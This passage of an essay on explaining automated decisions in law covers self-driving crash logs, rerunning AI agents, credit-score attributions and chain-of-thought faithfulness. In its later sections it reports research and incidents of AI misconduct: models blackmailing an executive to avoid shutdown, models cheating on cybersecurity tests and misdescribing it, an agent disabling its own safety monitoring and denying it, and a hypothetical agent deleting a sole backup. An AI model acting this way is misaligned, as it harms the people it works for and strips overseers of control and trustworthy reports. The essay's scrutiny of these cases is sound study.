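Lawyers will also ask about alternatives that aren't in the log. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) suggest answering "why didn't you do something else?" by showing that the planner's plan was no worse than one using the questioner's alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns this into a procedure in which an analyst translates the question into a constraint, has the planner solve the problem again under that constraint, and compares the two plans.

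If a lawyer asks why the car didn't steer around the object, the analyst reruns the planner on the stored inputs and requires the plan to include a swerve. If the new plan has a cost of 5.1, the car carried on because the cost of doing so was only 3.0. If the new plan has a cost of 2.5, the planner missed a plan that was better by its own cost measure, which would be good evidence of a defect. If the planner returns no plan, the answer is less clear, because Fox and colleagues warn that planners are typically bad at proving that something can't be done.

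The constraint needs careful wording, because if it only requires the plan to include a swerve, the planner can add a slight turn of the steering wheel and otherwise do what it did before. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) would require the alternative action, not the original one, to achieve the goal. In this case, the swerve, not the brakes, would have to keep the car from hitting the object.

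People do seem to ask this kind of question. In a user study with three small planning problems, *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* found that the vast majority of users' questions were contrastive and sorted them into seven types.

A court should be careful about comparing the scores a planner gives its options. The planner picks the plan with the best score it can find, so its choice will usually score better than the alternatives. An injured pedestrian's lawyer should ask for the collision risks separately, and remember that the planner calculates them from what the car identified the object as, even if that was wrong.

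### Tempe, March 2018

Reed and colleagues' example is based on a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car with a safety operator at the wheel killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The crash was logged in detail, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the main entries in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

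| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and other | Not moving, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Not moving, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it to the right |
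| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hold off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Plan to slow gradually; sound an alert |

The log and Uber's design rules explain the car's behaviour well. Whenever the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it ignored her earlier positions, so it kept losing track of her path across the road. It also had no provision for jaywalkers. Once it recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for a second in case of a false alarm. After that, it would brake up to its limit only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually and rely on the operator to intervene, but she had been looking at her phone.

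The software limited braking to 0.71 g (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity) and restricted how quickly it could build up. Police calculated that the car could have averaged 0.92 g when braking on that road. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency, and at 0.92 g it would have needed about 21 metres to stop. Brakes take a moment to act, so it might still have hit her, but much more slowly than at 39 mph. Whether the car "could have stopped" therefore depends partly on whether a court treats the software's limits as facts about the car or as Uber's choices.

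The published log lists only the winning labels, without scores, so a reader can't tell whether "pedestrian" ever scored almost as high. It also doesn't include the reason the system mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle.

Uber later ran the crash data through a newer version of its software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said this version would have recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is useful evidence of a safer design, though Uber ran the test itself and had changed several things at once. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the one-second pause, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, and the crash happened at about 40 mph.

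Federal law bars using any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages, so an injured person's lawyers may need to get the car's data themselves.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet further with her underneath. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the firm's report with a California regulator.

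Exponent could explain the second movement in detail. After a collision, the software chose a response based partly on where it estimated the impact had been. Just before contact, the lidar sensors it relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, and it wrongly concluded that she had hit the side of the car. Because of this error, it chose to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this. The car started moving again 0.05 seconds after stopping. It stopped for good only because the trapped woman made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

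Cruise's recall notice, as quoted by NHTSA, describes the defect by contrasting two options. The car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

The seconds before the collision are harder to explain. The car had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute. About 4.8 seconds before it hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But its planner checked only whether either of them would get in the car's way, so it didn't use those predictions to foresee the first crash. Exponent reviewed the motion-planning data frame by frame, but the public version of its report redacts most of the pages on planning, so an outsider can't tell whether the planner ever evaluated slowing down.

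*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the car did worse than Exponent's conclusions suggest. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had started to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. It sent the brake command 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent put more weight on its finding that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either. Koopman replies that the industry promises faster reactions than a human's. He also considers what the car did before the Nissan hit her. While she was crossing the car's lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time, although California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

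Exponent depended on Cruise for its data and said it couldn't guarantee that the data were complete. Regulators depended on Cruise too, and in meetings the day after the crash, Cruise staff tried to show them a 45-second video that included the dragging but never mentioned the dragging aloud. In three of those meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

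### Waymo and the school buses

A more recent investigation concerns a choice that involved both a car's software and a remote worker. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

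The exchange is good evidence of both the car's options and its reason for leaving. The car could keep waiting or leave, and it left after someone told it the signals were off. But the exchange doesn't explain why the car needed an answer from a person, or whether its own reading of the flashing lights still affected its decision once it had that answer. The worker's mistake needs a separate explanation, which the car's logs can't provide.

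The remote worker may not fully explain what happened. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because they could stop for a school bus and then set off again too early (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Regulators have many examples of the cars making the same choice but are still investigating its cause.

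The NTSB is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), uses video to describe the car's braking and places the crash about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The report doesn't mention whether the planner had evaluated any option slower than 17 mph.

### One network from camera to path

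Uber's and Cruise's software had separate parts for recognising objects, predicting their movements and planning, so investigators could look at what each part passed to the next. An end-to-end system replaces some or all of these parts with one learned network that turns camera images into a path. If Uber's car had worked this way, its log might have contained the images and the path, but no labels, predictions or rejected plan to steer right.

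Designers can also train such a network to output labels and predictions, but the path doesn't have to depend on them. Designers can also add a separate program that checks each path and rejects dangerous ones, and its log would list the options it actually rejected.

If a system can't list the options it had, someone has to run the network again to look for them. Alpamayo-1.5 generates its paths with some randomness, so in Cercola and colleagues' tests some paths ran into the obstacle and others missed it. The ones that missed show what else the model could have done. Rerunning a network that always gives the same path for the same images wouldn't reveal any alternatives.

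### Running a language model again

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A company could log the probabilities, but they cover only the next token. A court wants to know whether an agent could have asked before deleting a file, which may depend on thousands of tokens. Nobody can list every possible continuation of that length, so the company can only sample them.

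Suppose a company's agent, told to free up disk space, deletes the only backup of its customer records. An expert restores everything the model had in front of it just before it started on the problem, and runs it 100 times. In 88 runs it deletes the backup again, and in 12 it asks for permission first. So the model asks about 12% of the time. A standard formula for the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, is

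$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p$ = 0.12, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 20%. If the expert ran the model 1,000 times and it asked in 120 of them, the interval would narrow to between 10% and 14%.

The company that supplied the agent can't say that the agent had no alternative, or that the deletion was a fluke. Rare options are harder to rule out, because an action with a 1% chance has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. If an action never appears, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Someone also has to sort the 100 runs, which will all be worded differently. If the agent writes "I'll delete this unless you object" and deletes the backup two seconds later, the supplier and the customer may disagree about whether the agent asked for permission.

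Researchers already test agents by recording which of their available options they choose. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. The models could leave him alone, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs and GPT-4.1 in 80.

The result also depends on where the rerun starts. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) reran a model from each sentence of its written reasoning. Asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, the model first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, which is wrong because the first 6 needs only three binary digits. Reruns from the early sentences tended to end at 20, but in its thirteenth sentence the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, which led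 it to the correct answer, 19. Likewise, the backup agent might ask for permission in 12 out of 100 runs from the start of the task but in none once it has written that the backup looks redundant, so the supplier would presumably prefer the later starting point.

### What the company has to keep

An expert can't do any of this without the exact version of the model that was used, including its weights, because a newer model with the same name may behave quite differently. Companies update and retire models often, and a lawsuit may come years after the event, so somebody has to keep that version.

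The expert also needs the full context, including the developer's hidden instructions, the earlier messages, the descriptions of the tools the agent could use, any stored memories, and the written reasoning up to the point where the rerun starts. If the agent had read in a search result that the backup was a duplicate, a rerun without that result tests a different decision.

The company can store what the agent's tools returned in the original run, but not what they would have returned if the agent had done something else. An expert doesn't need those missing results if she only wants to know the agent's next action. To follow a different course to its end, she has to simulate the company's systems, and the other side can then dispute the simulation.

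Finally, the company must keep the sampling settings. The most important is usually the temperature. The software divides the model's scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the leading option more likely. If two options score 2.0 and 0.5, the second is chosen 18% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 5% at 0.5, and never at 0. An expert who used the wrong temperature could therefore list an alternative that was never possible or omit one that was.

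Even perfect records may not reproduce the original run. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) reports that a model given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. The answers differed because servers process requests in groups of varying size, which slightly changes the rounding. This matters less for resampling, which estimates how often the model does something and doesn't need to repeat one run exactly.

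The law doesn't yet require most of this. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months, but the 2026 amendments postponed these duties. Even when they apply, the logs needn't contain enough information to run the system again.

### Available but not considered

If the agent asks for permission in 12 out of 100 reruns, asking was an available option, but that doesn't mean the agent considered it in the run where it deleted the backup. The random choice of a word early in that run may have led it to delete the backup without considering asking. A planner's log, by contrast, records what the planner evaluated on that occasion.

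Resampling can also miss options that a model considers. An agent might consider asking for permission in all 100 runs but reject the idea each time, so the count would be 0 out of 100. A court that saw only the count couldn't distinguish this agent from one that never thought of asking. The court would need evidence from the agent's written reasoning, if that is reliable, or from inside the network to tell them apart.

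## Can a model's reasons be worked out from its inputs and outputs?

Most credit, hiring and insurance models produce only a score, with no written reasoning, and the company that owns one may not let anybody look inside it. But an expert who can run the model can enter any number of invented applicants and see how the score changes. *Feature attribution* uses such runs to divide a score among the inputs, so a bank can report how many points an applicant lost because of her debts. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Both methods explain a decision after the fact and work on almost any model. Companies may soon need them more often, since a Colorado law will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

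### Dividing up a score

Suppose a bank starts every applicant at 40 points, adds one point for each $1,000 of income and subtracts one for each $1,000 of debt, or two if the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. The bank approves scores of 70 or more. An applicant who earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and missed a payment last month scores 40 + 40 − 20 = 60, so the bank refuses her.

To find out how much her debts cost her, an analyst would usually calculate a Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in the 1950s how to share winnings fairly among players who cooperate. Here the inputs are the players. The analyst picks someone to compare the applicant with, changes that person's inputs to the applicant's one at a time, and notes how far the score moves at each step. The movement can depend on the order of the changes, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible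 order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is a set of inputs the analyst has already changed, and *v*(*S*) is the resulting score. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before input *i*.

A typical approved customer earns $42,000, owes $4,000, has missed no payments and scores 78. Adding the extra $6,000 of debt lowers the score by 6 points if the analyst does it before adding the missed payment, and by 12 if she does it afterwards, because the extra debt then counts double. Each happens in three of the six possible orders, so the debts account for an average of −9 points. The missed payment accounts for −7 and income for −2, which together make up the 18-point drop from 78 to 60.

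With a different comparison, the same applicant gets different attributions.

| Comparison | Income, debts, missed payment | Score | Due to income | Due to debts | Due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical approved customer | $42,000, $4,000, no | 78 | −2 | −9 | −7 |
| Typical homeowner | $55,000, $8,000, no | 87 | −15 | −3 | −9 |
| Typical applicant who only just passed | $42,000, $9,000, no | 73 | −2 | −1.5 | −9.5 |

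Each comparison ranks a different factor first, although the applicant's score of 60 and the bank's refusal stay the same. Real tools usually compare her with a whole population. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that, for several common methods, this amounts to comparing her with each member in turn and averaging the results. An attribution therefore explains why she got her score rather than the scores of the population she is compared with.

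Shapley's rule is provably the only one that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, which makes its numbers seem authoritative. But the proof applies only after someone has decided what the score would be when some inputs are "missing". *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that people make this decision in many ways, with very different results. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) calls the choice of comparison population "arbitrary".

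Merrick and Taly give an example in which an attribution method largely misses sex discrimination. A hypothetical removals firm uses a model that recommends only men who can lift heavy loads. Nine in ten applicants are men, and half of all applicants, none of them women, can lift heavy loads. For a man the model recommends, one version of SHAP, the best-known attribution method, assigns 0.472 to his lifting ability and 0.028 to his sex. His sex gets so little credit because almost everyone in the comparison population is male, even though the model would reject any woman, however strong.

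They also test a cruder model that recommends every man and ignores lifting. The same version of SHAP divides the credit equally between sex and lifting. All the good lifters in the data are men, so knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict that the model will recommend him, and SHAP counts this as a contribution. Another version, KernelSHAP, correctly gives lifting no credit for the cruder model, but still gives sex only a tenth of the credit for the first model.

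### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a kind of explanation that doesn't require people to understand the model. In their example, a lender tells someone that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. The ideal counterfactual is the smallest change that gives the other decision. If *x* is the applicant's data, *f* is the model and *y′* is the result she wanted, it is the *x′* that solves

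$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

where *d* measures how far apart two sets of data are.

The bank's applicant needs 10 more points, and any of these changes would give her exactly 10:

- She earns $50,000.
- She owes $5,000.
- She hasn't missed a payment.
- She earns $42,000 and owes $6,000.

All four statements are true, and the bank could send her any of them. Debts came last in the homeowner comparison, yet halving hers would be enough to get her the loan. Which change is smallest depends on *d*, which someone has to choose. In dollars, paying off $5,000 is a smaller change than earning $10,000 more. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by $20,000 and debts by $5,000, the rise in income counts as 0.5 and the debt repayment as 1, making the rise the smaller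 change.

They tested this choice on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance-exam score and their race. They looked for the smallest change that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With an unscaled distance, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. After they scaled the inputs, the same student needed a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34 instead of 18.

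Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the closest one may involve something they can't change. Even a good counterfactual can mislead because, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out, the person acting on it has to assume that it will still hold if her other circumstances change in the meantime. If the bank's applicant borrowed $3,000 for a course and then got a job paying $50,000, she would score 64, and the bank would refuse her again.

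### What the two methods can prove

Counterfactuals suit legal tests that depend on whether the result would have been different. In the law-school experiment, the suggested changes for every Black student in the examples included making the student white. This is good evidence that the predictions depended on race, though the law may still accept a justification for that. The suggested changes for white students didn't alter race, so someone who saw only those would have found no sign of the bias. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't mention race can't show that race was irrelevant.

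A true counterfactual may also satisfy a duty to explain. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, thinks counterfactuals might help meet the Court of Justice's requirements in CK's case. They also appear to avoid some of the objections that have led philosophers to call for revising or rejecting the right to explanation, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026).

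Attributions look better suited to listing an American lender's "principal reasons" because they rank the factors, though the ranking again depends on the comparison group. An attribution of zero is weak evidence that the model ignored an input. If having children raises an applicant's score compared with some people and lowers it compared with others, the effects can average out to zero even though the model uses that input.

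Neither method describes the steps inside a model. Suppose one model estimates each applicant's ethnicity from her postcode and takes off points for it, while another takes off the same points for the postcode directly. Their scores never differ, so their attributions and counterfactuals are identical. Running the models more times would not reveal the estimate, though a court deciding whether the postcode was a proxy for ethnicity would want to know about it and ask the developers how it came to be in the model.

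The methods also don't show whether a decision was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this for several of them, even when the applicant combines the explanation with a sensible rule about how lending should work. Suppose the bank's applicant owed $5,050. She would score 69.9 and the bank would refuse her, but it would approve her if she owed $5,000. If people this similar should get the same decision, the bank must be wrong in one of these two cases, but the mistake might be the approval rather than the refusal. The rule also has exceptions, since a lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

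Freiesleben and colleagues' result for LIME is weaker still. This attribution method makes small changes to the applicant's details and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. Suppose the formula shows that a higher income would lower her estimated chance of repaying, when a higher income should raise it. If the formula fits the model well enough, some of the model's estimates for people very similar to her must be wrong, but its decisions about them could all still be right. They expect a version of Shapley values to do even worse, because it relies on the model's outputs for people very unlike her.

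Retraining the model can provide stronger evidence. If a lender could equally well have ended up with any of 100 models, and 30 of them would approve the applicant, then a lender that picks one at random has at least a 30% chance of making the wrong decision about her. This holds whichever decision her data support, provided the data are accurate. But the calculation requires all 100 models, so an explanation of the one in use isn't enough.

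*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a further proof, about how much a single explanation reveals about a model. It considers all the models a lender might be using, given the decision and whatever else is known. An explanation counts as informative if it narrows these to a less complex group, with complexity measured by how well the models in the group could fit random data. If we know only that the lender uses a decision tree of unknown size, a SHAP explanation isn't informative in this sense. Counterfactuals aren't informative about smooth functions in general either.

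These explanations become informative if the lender also discloses that its decision trees are shallow or that its scores can't change faster than a certain rate, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold for everyone sufficiently like the applicant. Günther and colleagues conclude that current methods are "meaningless" without such additions. That seems too strong for a court hearing one person's case. If the bank's applicant learns that she would have been approved with debts of $5,000, she knows one fact about how the model would have treated her, and it may be the fact she needs. She can't infer from it how the model treats anybody else, which is a bigger problem for a regulator trying to assess the whole model.

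### Choosing a convenient explanation

A bank wants the most revealing explanation of its model when debugging it, but not when a customer may sue. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this conflict of interest makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for legal disputes, because the bank can pick a convenient one without stating anything false.

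They applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction about one person and got four clearly different explanations. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. When two models made the same decision about a typical person, fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked on one also worked on the other. They also trained one classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another on randomly assigned labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

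Bordt and colleagues also say that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. This is right about how much each input contributed. The applicant's missed payment doubled the points she lost for her debts, and there is no correct way to divide those points between the debts and the missed payment, just as there is no correct way to divide a field's area between its length and its width. But the model still carried out one particular calculation, and an account of that calculation could be true or false even if no single division of the points is correct.

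In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often run into conflicting explanations from these methods. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

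Some of these disagreements are harmless, because the methods measure different things. LIME measures the effect of small changes to the applicant's data, while SHAP compares her with other people, so both can be right. But banks rarely explain in their notices to customers which of these they measured.

Agreement between several methods is not enough reason for a court to trust an explanation, because it may reflect how the bank trained the model rather than how reliable the explanations are. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gave developers a way to adjust how much the methods disagree while training a model. This was meant to help developers, but Günther and colleagues report that other researchers have found ways to train models so that their explanations always look harmless.

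An existing attribution method can be fairly simple to cheat. Many methods run the model on mixtures of two people's data that match no real customer, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A lender could therefore build a model that scores real people by postcode and these impossible people by income. The attributions would then point to income, although real customers' decisions would still be based on postcode.

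Lawyers and computer scientists have tried to work out which methods the law should accept. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) considers what European law requires of explanations, including in areas of law that the debate about the AI Act has neglected. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by how well their faithfulness, robustness and complexity meet the Act's requirements. A ranking like this could keep the worst methods out of court, but a bank using an approved method could still choose the comparison population. Günther and colleagues also note that an explanation can be faithful and stable but completely trivial.

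### Testing the model directly

An examiner can check a bank's explanation only if she can run the bank's model. Bordt and colleagues point out that she then hardly needs the explanation, because she can test the model for whatever worries her.

The removals firm example shows how much better a counterfactual can work when the examiner chooses it. SHAP attributed almost none of the man's recommendation to his sex, but if an examiner changes "male" to "female" and runs the model again, his score falls from 1 to 0. Because she chose what to change, the firm could not offer her a more flattering counterfactual.

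She can also run the model on a large set of applicants she has put together herself and compare approval rates between groups. Wachter and colleagues, who want everyone to receive counterfactuals, agree that large-scale statistics are probably the best way to find systematic bias. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let the affected people try a limited number of alternative inputs. The bank's applicant could then discover all four ways of reaching 70 points, not just the one the bank chose to mention.

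Direct tests have limits. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has over a million possible input combinations, and the examiner has to guess which ones matter. If she changes only one input, she can miss the influence of a proxy, or of a factor when another would have produced the same result without it. She also needs to check that the bank has given her the model it actually uses, which she could do by rerunning some of its recorded decisions. Even then, a test may not show how the model used sex, though proof that sex changed the result is enough for a claim like Mr James's over the swimming pool.

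### Models that people can read

The bank's scoring rule took three sentences to state. Anyone who has it can calculate every attribution and counterfactual in this example, and can work out how the bank would treat any other applicant. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models like this, which are interpretable by design, instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. According to Leonelli's summary in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), Rudin objects that such explanations are unstable and often unfaithful, and come with no formal guarantees.

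This is a realistic option in lending, where, according to Górski, financial institutions often prefer simple models because their staff find them easy to work with. Logistic regression, a common type, multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The attribution methods also work best on simple models, though people need them least there. For example, when a model just adds up the separate effects of its inputs, SHAP recovers those effects.

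Simple models can be nearly as accurate as complex ones when the data are a table of meaningful facts about people, although Krishna and colleagues note that deep neural networks often do better. Bordt and colleagues compared linear regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on diabetes data. The two performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of their predictions. On the breast cancer data, their error rates were similarly low.

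These are small research datasets, and a lender with millions of customers might gain more from a complicated model. The lender could measure the gain by training a simple model and a complicated one on the same records. A court or regulator could reasonably ask for that comparison before accepting that the lender needed a model it couldn't explain. If the simple model were slightly worse, somebody would have to decide whether reasons that people can check are worth a few more bad loans.

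A readable rule can still be a bad one. The bank's applicant can see that her missed payment doubled the penalty for her debts, but not whether it should have, or why somebody chose that penalty. The rule may also be less readable than it looks. If one of its inputs is a score bought from a credit agency, the rule still depends on an opaque calculation, now made by another company. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested them in disputes between opponents.

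Leonelli argues that language models have made Rudin's choice unavailable in many areas, because a decision tree can't replace a language model. He proposes using a language model to read an applicant's documents, a Bayesian network to make the decision, and the language model again to write the reply. A Bayesian network is an explicit diagram of the relevant facts and the probabilities connecting them. Experts would draw it up in advance, and an applicant could challenge it point by point. But the language model would still have to turn ordinary writing into the network's categories, which Leonelli treats as an unsolved problem. If it misread a letter about someone's income, the network could calculate correctly but from the wrong figure.

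## Can a language model's account of its own reasoning be believed?

Attributions and counterfactuals produce numbers that somebody has to turn into reasons, whereas a language model can write its own reasons. Suppose the agent that deleted the company's only backup had written, just before it acted, that the backup looked redundant. When the company's lawyer later asks why it deleted the file, it replies that the disk was nearly full and the file seemed to be a duplicate. The two accounts agree, but the agent produced them in different ways, and both could be false.

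The sentence about redundancy is *written reasoning*, the step-by-step text a model produces before its answer. Each token a language model produces is based on an input that includes everything it has written so far. The sentence was therefore part of the model's input when it issued the command to delete, and may have helped cause that command.

The reply to the lawyer came after the deletion, so it can't have caused it. To produce the reply, the model runs again on a longer text that includes the lawyer's question. It may have information about what caused the deletion, because it recomputes much of what it computed before. But nothing makes it use that information, and it could write an equally convincing reply by reading the transcript and guessing, as the lawyer could.

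### Asking afterwards

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, added 36 and 59. Part of the network worked roughly like a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while other parts calculated. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had probably learned this description from texts about how people add.

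Models also give unreliable accounts of their own misconduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or getting around network restrictions. When asked, they both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. This figure may understate how accurate their accounts were, since it apparently excludes cases where a model described its shortcut accurately but thought the rules allowed it. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring and then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their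 own monitoring* (2026).

AISI and OpenAI could check these accounts against records of what the models did. There is usually no record of why a model did something, so a false account of its reasons is much harder to catch.

### Planting a cause

Researchers can test a model's account of its reasoning by introducing a known influence on its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

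*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions with written hints. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not acknowledge the hint noticeably more often. The rate also varied greatly with the type of hint.

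| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The top row should worry a public body whose model has access to last year's refusal of the same claimant, because that refusal could sway the new decision without appearing in the reasoning.

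These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed. A second way of judging the same outputs raised Young's overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Barez and colleagues, also warn that hint tests can make reasoning look less faithful than it is. Telling a court that written reasoning is "70% reliable" would therefore be misleading.

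Young also compared the written reasoning with the final answer, which is often the only text that users see. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a question with four options gets a short answer, which leaves little room to discuss anything else. Either way, a claimant who receives only the final answer gets less information than the written reasoning would provide.

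The figures give a rough idea of how little it means when an account leaves something out. Suppose a caseworker has put an improper note in a benefits file, and a judge thinks it as likely as not that the note swayed the model. The model's reasoning doesn't mention the note. If models mention such a note in 69.7% of the cases where it sways them, and never mention it otherwise, the chance that it swayed this one falls from 50% to

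$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.303}{0.5 \times 0.303 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 23\%$$

At the 35.5% rate in the top row of the table, the chance falls only to 39%. If the judge has only the final answer and uses the 28.6% figure, the chance falls to 42%, so the omission is very weak evidence. A mention is stronger evidence, but a model can also mention a note to say that it is disregarding it.

Young had to compare the models' answers with and without the hints to know that the hints mattered. An expert who suspects that the caseworker's note influenced the model can likewise remove the note and run the model again. She can then see whether the note made a difference without relying on the model's stated reasoning.

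### Citing the right law

In law, the stated ground for a decision can matter as much as the result, as it does for American agencies under the *Chenery* rule. If an agency's model cites one provision but would have reached the same verdict under any other, the court can learn little from the citation about how the model decided.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested for this with seven open-weight models, usually on 30 cases per comparison. They told each model to reason step by step, name the law it relied on and give a verdict. Then they changed the law and kept the facts the same. They used four collections of legal material:

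- ECHR contains the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In the main comparison, the model decides whether there was a violation of Article 8, on private and family life, and then of Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment.
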